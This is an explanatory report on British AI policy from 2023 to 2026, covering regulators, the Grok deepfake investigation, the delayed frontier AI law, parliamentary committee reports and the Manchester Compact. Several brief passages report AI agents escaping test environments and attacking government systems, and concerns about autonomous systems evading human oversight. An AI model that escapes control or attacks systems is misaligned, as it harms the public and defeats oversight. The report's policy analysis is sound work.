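By February 2024 the UK government had recruited a team to monitor AI risks across sectors. It promised to consult on a risk register and on a plan for evaluating the framework, to set up a steering committee with regulators by the spring, and to review regulators' powers. It funded a pilot advice service, the AI and Digital Hub, instead of a full regulatory sandbox. The hub opened in April 2024 and took innovators' questions that involved more than one of four regulators: the FCA, the ICO, the Competition and Markets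 Authority and Ofcom, the communications regulator.

The risk team, the first guidance and the advice service were in place within about a year of the white paper. Rishi Sunak called an election for July 2024 before ministers had decided whether the legal duty to have due regard was necessary. The new Labour government turned its attention to a law on the most powerful models, and Parliament never enacted the duty. Regulators still lacked expertise after the change of government. In January 2025 the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, which the entrepreneur Matt Clifford wrote for ministers, recommended funding regulators to expand their AI capabilities and described some of the gaps as urgent.

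### What the regulators reported

Ministers had asked the 14 bodies to publish their strategies by 30 April 2024, covering the risks in their fields, their current skills and their plans for the next year. The strategies came out that spring and showed how unequal the regulators were.

The ICO said the five principles largely matched data protection principles it already enforced. The FCA explained how its existing rules on consumer protection, governance and senior managers' responsibilities covered each principle. The medicines regulator planned to move many AI medical products into higher risk classes, which would mean stricter checks before sale. Ofcom said it had around 60 AI experts on its staff. The EHRC warned that limited resources restricted how far it could expand its work on AI, and chose a few priorities, including recruitment and police use of facial recognition.

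The strategies are good evidence that large regulators could apply the principles without a statutory duty, partly because their own laws already required similar things. The EHRC had different difficulties, and a duty to consider the principles would not have given it more staff. But it enforces discrimination law across the whole economy, including in many of the areas where the Ada Lovelace Institute found no effective sector regulator.

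### AI in financial services

Finance should be one of the easier tests for the UK's approach, because its regulators are experienced and have strong powers, and AWO had rated its protections the best of the three cases. But the Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published on 20 January, criticised the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA for a "wait-and-see" approach. *Financial services exposed to 'serious harm' from AI risks* (Jones, 2026) reported the MPs' conclusion that the three institutions "are not doing enough to manage the risks".

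More than three quarters of UK financial firms were already using AI, according to the committee. The FCA argued that its existing rules were flexible enough. Linklaters' *FCA set deadline for giving UK firms more AI guidance* gives the example of the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Under this duty, a bank might tell customers when it uses AI, or check that a system does not discriminate against vulnerable people. The committee wanted the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how the duty and the rules on individual accountability apply to AI. A senior manager may know that they are responsible for a lending model but not how well they are expected to understand it.

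The committee also recommended stress tests to see how the financial system would cope with an AI-related shock. It urged the Treasury to use its power to bring technology suppliers that are critical to finance under the financial regulators' supervision. The Treasury had held this power since January 2025 but a year later had not designated any suppliers.

The three institutions' replies appeared on 16 April in the Treasury Committee's *AI in financial services* (2026). According to Financial Institutions News' *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (2026), all three rejected the "wait and see" description, saying that existing rules already applied to AI and that they would intervene in proportion to the risk. Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) reports that the Treasury agreed with the committee that safe adoption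 offered significant opportunities for consumers and the economy, but said it did not support adoption at any cost.

The regulators were right that AI in finance was already regulated, and general rules have the advantage of surviving changes in technology. But the committee complained largely that firms did not know what those rules required of them, and saying that the rules exist does not answer that complaint. British companies had complained about the same uncertainty before the white paper. The delay over technology suppliers is even harder to defend as flexibility, because Parliament had already provided the power to act.

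### Ofcom and Grok

The white paper had listed deepfake pornography (realistic fake sexual images or videos of real people) as an example of an AI risk. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X began asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, including children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days.

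Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January under the Online Safety Act 2023. The Act requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content, protect users from it and remove it quickly once they know about it. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, and in serious cases can ask a court to have a service blocked in the UK. X restricted the image tool within days of the investigation opening, though it was also under pressure from other governments. In February the ICO began investigating whether X and Grok's developer, xAI, had used people's data lawfully.

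Existing regulators could therefore act quickly on a new kind of AI harm. But Ofcom's power came from a detailed statute with large fines, and the five principles would have given it no comparable enforcement powers.

The Online Safety Act also left a gap. It applies mainly to search engines and services where users share content with each other, with separate rules on age checks for pornography. The Act clearly covers X, but Grok also has its own app and website, where users can make images without posting them on a social network. Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images on this standalone service, even though the same model could produce the same images on X.

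Criminal law covered part of the gap. In 2025 Parliament had made it an offence to create intimate images of adults without their consent, but ministers had not brought the offence into force when the scandal began. They did so in February 2026, and promised to bring all AI chatbots under the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 then made it an offence to make or supply tools for creating such images, so prosecutors could pursue the maker of a "nudification" app as well as its users. The maker of a general image generator like Grok is harder to prosecute, at least over images of child abuse, because the offence for those images covers only specialised tools.

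## The promised AI law, its delays and the disputes of 2026

In the July 2024 election, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Existing regulators would continue to govern uses of AI such as lending and recruitment under the 2023 framework, and a new law would cover the few frontier developers whose models no single regulator oversaw. The Conservatives had argued for such a law in February 2024 but had not committed to one.

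The King's Speech of 17 July 2024, which set out the new government's legislative plans, was more tentative. Ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models, but their list of bills for the session included no AI bill.

### The narrow bill

Peter Kyle, the new technology secretary, said in November 2024 that he would legislate the following year. He wanted to make the developers' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and to give AISI more independence from ministers. The Guardian later reported that ministers had hoped to publish, before Christmas, a short bill requiring companies to hand over their large models to AISI for testing. This would have fixed the main weakness of the arrangement made at Bletchley, under which AISI could test a model only if the developer agreed. The bill would have placed no duties on the banks,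 hospitals and employers that use AI.

In February 2025 the Guardian reported that the bill would not appear before the summer. Labour sources told the paper that ministers had delayed it because Donald Trump's return to the White House had made them reluctant to do anything that might put AI companies off the UK. That month the UK and the United States declined to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration. Ministers also renamed AISI the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on crime and national security.

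Copyright caused a further delay. The House of Lords had repeatedly held up the government's data bill over the use of creative works to train AI, and by June 2025 Kyle was planning a "comprehensive" AI bill that would cover copyright as well as safety. That bill would have to wait for the next session of Parliament, at least a year away. Adding copyright made the safety law much harder to pass, because it set the technology industry against the creative industries, whereas a testing duty would have affected a handful of companies.

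### Growth measures and the 2026 King's Speech

Meanwhile, ministers focused mostly on growth. The AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 called for more computing capacity and wider use of AI in public services. In October 2025 DSIT proposed an AI Growth Lab, a group of sandboxes where firms could test AI products while the authorities temporarily relaxed particular rules. The 2023 government had started with an advice service instead.

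A member of Parliament's human rights committee told a witness that critics had accused the action plan of putting innovation before effective regulation, according to evidence published by UK Parliament. In a debate on 8 January 2026, recorded by the website Parallel Parliament (2026), a peer who wanted the industry to grow also criticised the delay, complaining that companies had to prepare for potentially heavy-handed measures and yet were left "in a state of flux". While ministers keep promising and postponing the law, the public goes without its protection and companies still face some of the uncertainty that regulation brings.

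The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 contained no AI bill, but it included a Regulating for Growth Bill with wider powers to run sandboxes. These powers concern the uses of AI. They might let a firm test a diagnostic tool with some rules relaxed, but they would not impose any obligations on frontier developers.

Three weeks later, in a Lords debate also recorded by Parallel Parliament, a peer pointed out that the government was passing cross-sector legislation on cyber security but had "hesitated on a comparable approach to AI safety". The peer said this was partly because the government feared impeding growth, and partly because private companies are developing AI, whereas government laboratories developed early nuclear technology.

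### A new prime minister

The government's view of most AI had hardly changed since 2023. In a written answer to Parliament on 28 April 2026, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan said regulators should deal with nearly all AI systems "at the point of use". Ministers had reportedly worked on a law that would require developers to test frontier models before release, but they shelved it in Keir Starmer's last months as prime minister.

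Andy Burnham, who succeeded Starmer in 2026, abolished DSIT, the department that had written the white paper and was supposed to coordinate the regulators. Science and innovation went to the business department. Narayan moved to the Cabinet Office and began attending Cabinet, which gave AI a minister closer to the centre of government.

Pressure for a law grew quickly that autumn. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) attributes this partly to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who accused AI companies of failing to act responsibly, and partly to reports that AI agents from American laboratories had attacked government systems in Australia, the United States and Canada. More than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the Labour MP Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that would surpass human abilities and might escape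 human control. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

Narayan argued against legislating by telling an audience at the Labour conference that the UK had effectively banned superintelligence already, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the country. He would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, thought he was overstating the legal position. Training a model on unlicensed works can infringe copyright, but this usually leads to a civil claim by the owners and is unlikely to be a crime. A developer can also train its model abroad. Getty Images dropped its training claim against Stability AI in the English courts after accepting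 that there was no evidence the training had taken place in the UK. Copyright law therefore offers little protection against a dangerous model built abroad and sold in the UK.

Narayan (2026) was more cautious in a letter of 23 September to Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business and science committee. He wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

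### The human rights committee's AI bill

*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published by the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 14 September, made the most ambitious proposal for regulating the uses of AI. The committee, which Sobel chairs and which has members from both houses, had held ten evidence sessions and received more than 70 written submissions. It called for a new AI regulator and a dedicated AI bill that would ban the most dangerous uses, regulate others according to their risk, and impose strong sanctions on organisations that damage human rights.

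This is much closer to the EU's design than to the white paper's. Most of the committee's examples involved decisions about particular people. It had heard about systems that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities, flag workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause, and scan faces in public places without consent. Many laws might apply to such systems, but the committee found the legal landscape "patchy and confused", with many regulators and nobody to coordinate them. People often do not know that an organisation has used AI on them, which makes it hard to complain to any regulator.

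The committee also objected that large developers could pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems, which often have fewer resources and are less able to spot the risks. It argued that whoever is best able to prevent the harm should be responsible for it. The Conservative government had described the same problem in 2024, using the example of an accountancy firm that was liable for bias in a model it had not trained. The committee's bill would therefore cover developers too, although it started from the harm that AI does to people when it is used.

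The government replied on 20 November and emphasised the continuing role of specialist regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This was also the main argument in 2023, and it is still partly convincing. A new AI regulator would have to learn about prisons, workplaces and policing, and it would compete with existing regulators for scarce experts. But some of the committee's examples come from areas such as employment, which have no specialist regulator.

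### The AI clause in the cyber security bill

The closest the government has come to a law on frontier AI is a clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025) records that ministers introduced the bill on 12 November 2025. It would tighten security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extend them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. These organisations would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

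On 12 October 2026 the government promised to consider using the bill against AI risks as well. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) mentions attacks that use AI and "loss of control", in which autonomous systems evade human oversight. Ministers wanted to find out about near misses as well as serious incidents, so that others could learn from them. Narayan said the government would "legislate wherever necessary" and told developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks.

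The government tabled its amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's purpose as helping the government understand how AI cyber security incidents occur and stop them from happening again. Ministers would set the details later in secondary legislation, after consulting industry.

Smith (2026) reads the clause much more broadly in the critical article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. The bill lets regulators designate a company as a critical supplier if a failure of its systems could seriously disrupt an essential service. Smith argues that if an energy company or data centre used an AI model, both the model and its developer could therefore come within the bill's scope, wherever the developer was located. The government could then inspect the developer, test its systems or require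 it to test its own models, and could impose sanctions if it refused.

Both accounts can be true, because a government can take a wide power for a modest purpose. The clause's practical reach will depend largely on the secondary legislation, which Parliament can normally only accept or reject. Smith also complained that ministers had added the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, and Smith expected MPs and peers to have only one real chance to examine it. That objection is fair, given that the clause could become the UK's first legal power over frontier developers.

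The clause is also an odd mixture of the two kinds of regulation. It could place duties on a developer, but only when someone else uses its model to run an essential service. This fits the white paper's principle of regulating AI in context, and it gives the government a way to reach foreign companies through their British customers. But the clause would probably not cover a very capable model that no essential service relied on, or one that a developer used only in its own laboratory.

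Parliament had not passed the bill by the end of November, and the government was planning another amendment after an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions on 27 November that Burnham said AI tools had enabled. The bill's new rules did not cover government services, and the amendment would commit ministers to review whether to extend them.

### Ten gaps in the oversight of developers

Byrne's committee opened its inquiry into AI safety on 13 October. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic described the safety concerns that had led them to leave, and representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then answered questions about that evidence. *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) announced that the committee would judge the protections proposed for the cyber bill against what it heard.

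Its first report was the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November. The report mainly concerns frontier developers, whereas the human rights committee had started from the people AI affects. It identifies ten gaps in the UK's framework, several of which are about information: AISI has no legal right of access to models, developers do not have to report incidents or provide safety evidence before release, nobody independently verifies their claims, and whistleblowers have too little protection.

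Other gaps are about control. The UK has not defined which harms and risks are unacceptable, and no public body has the power to restrict or halt a model's deployment. There are too few controls on how developers train, contain and internally use models before release. The committee also wanted stronger safeguards for "irreversible release". A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. The tenth gap is liability and redress.

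The committee recommended measures to fill each gap, including a regulator able to halt a dangerous model. It praised AISI's work but noted that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee action when AISI and a company disagreed about a model's safety. This matters more now that AI agents have broken out of test environments and entered government systems, incidents the committee said were damaging public trust.

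Byrne's committee presented its proposals as good for growth. It cited estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to the UK's economic output, and argued that people and businesses would not adopt AI widely unless they trusted it. It also hoped that British firms could export AI assurance services, which test and check AI systems. The committee offered less evidence that regulation would increase trust in AI than it did for the growth AI might bring.

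The committee proposed combining targeted rules for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention, because it did not think one law would be enough. It acknowledged that most leading developers are based in the United States and China, beyond the UK's jurisdiction. This is the main difficulty for any British law on frontier models, and the government has made it central to its own case.

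### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November, Burnham quoted a letter from AISI, sent the day before, to the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of Commons committees (transcript, *Evidence from the Prime Minister*, 2026). AISI wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that it had evidence this was speeding up development. It believed, though it remained "highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham added that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

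His answer was an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which he hopes to conclude at the G20 summit of major economies in November 2027, during the UK's presidency. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives its four proposed guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly;
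- independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks;
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, AISI is to publish details of new international standards for discussion. Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and pointed to another £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI, cyber defences and protecting public services.

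When MPs asked about an AI bill, Burnham indicated that common international principles should come before further national legislation, Business Quarter reported. He said the cyber bill could be used to add some requirements but did not fully deal with the wider problem. He also accepted that some safeguards might be needed before the 2027 summit. The government has no timetable for an AI bill, and if it waits for the summit, a law on frontier developers is unlikely to take effect before 2028.

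Byrne welcomed the guardrails, which resembled parts of his committee's report, but doubted whether companies would cooperate. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he said that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how the company used AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that people in the laboratories, including at Anthropic, were worried about the pace of development and had told him governments needed to intervene. Their concern may well be sincere, but a developer that wants industry-wide rules may still prefer to decide for itself what outsiders can read.

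### Access to frontier models

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, went further than Burnham. He told the BBC on 6 December that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty (Constantin, 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*). He argued that no country could pass such a law on its own, and that if the UK legislated, it might find it had "lost access to the frontier models". He thought that having rules with no one to regulate was as bad as having all the companies and no rules. This is in tension with Burnham's third guardrail, since the UK is asking other countries to agree to independent checks that it will not yet require itself.

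Losing access would harm Britain. Smith notes that the country relies on American and Chinese models, and that defenders need the best ones to find security flaws before attackers do. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but an American company owns it. Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Countries routinely do this with imported medicines and cars. The UK could not stop an American company from training a model in the United States, but it could make testing a condition of selling the model to British customers.

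Much therefore depends on whether developers would accept the condition or leave. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. The UK had no law on frontier models, so such a law cannot explain its 7%. The EU has binding duties for general-purpose models and strict data protection rules, yet most models reached it on time. The figures suggest that regulation may cause some delays, but they do not support the claim that developers would abandon a large market. However, the UK is a smaller market than the EU and has less bargaining power. Even a short delay could matter if the delayed model was the best one for cyber defence.

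Officials also fear that AISI could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator is created, the Guardian reported. Companies may well share less with a body whose findings could lead to a ban or a fine, and a developer could avoid a British test by launching later in the UK. Parliament could reduce companies' reluctance to share by keeping AISI as a research body and giving the enforcement powers to another body. But a legal duty would at least guarantee testing before a British launch. Blaise Metreweli, the head of the intelligence service MI6, had called days earlier for testing before release to become the norm.
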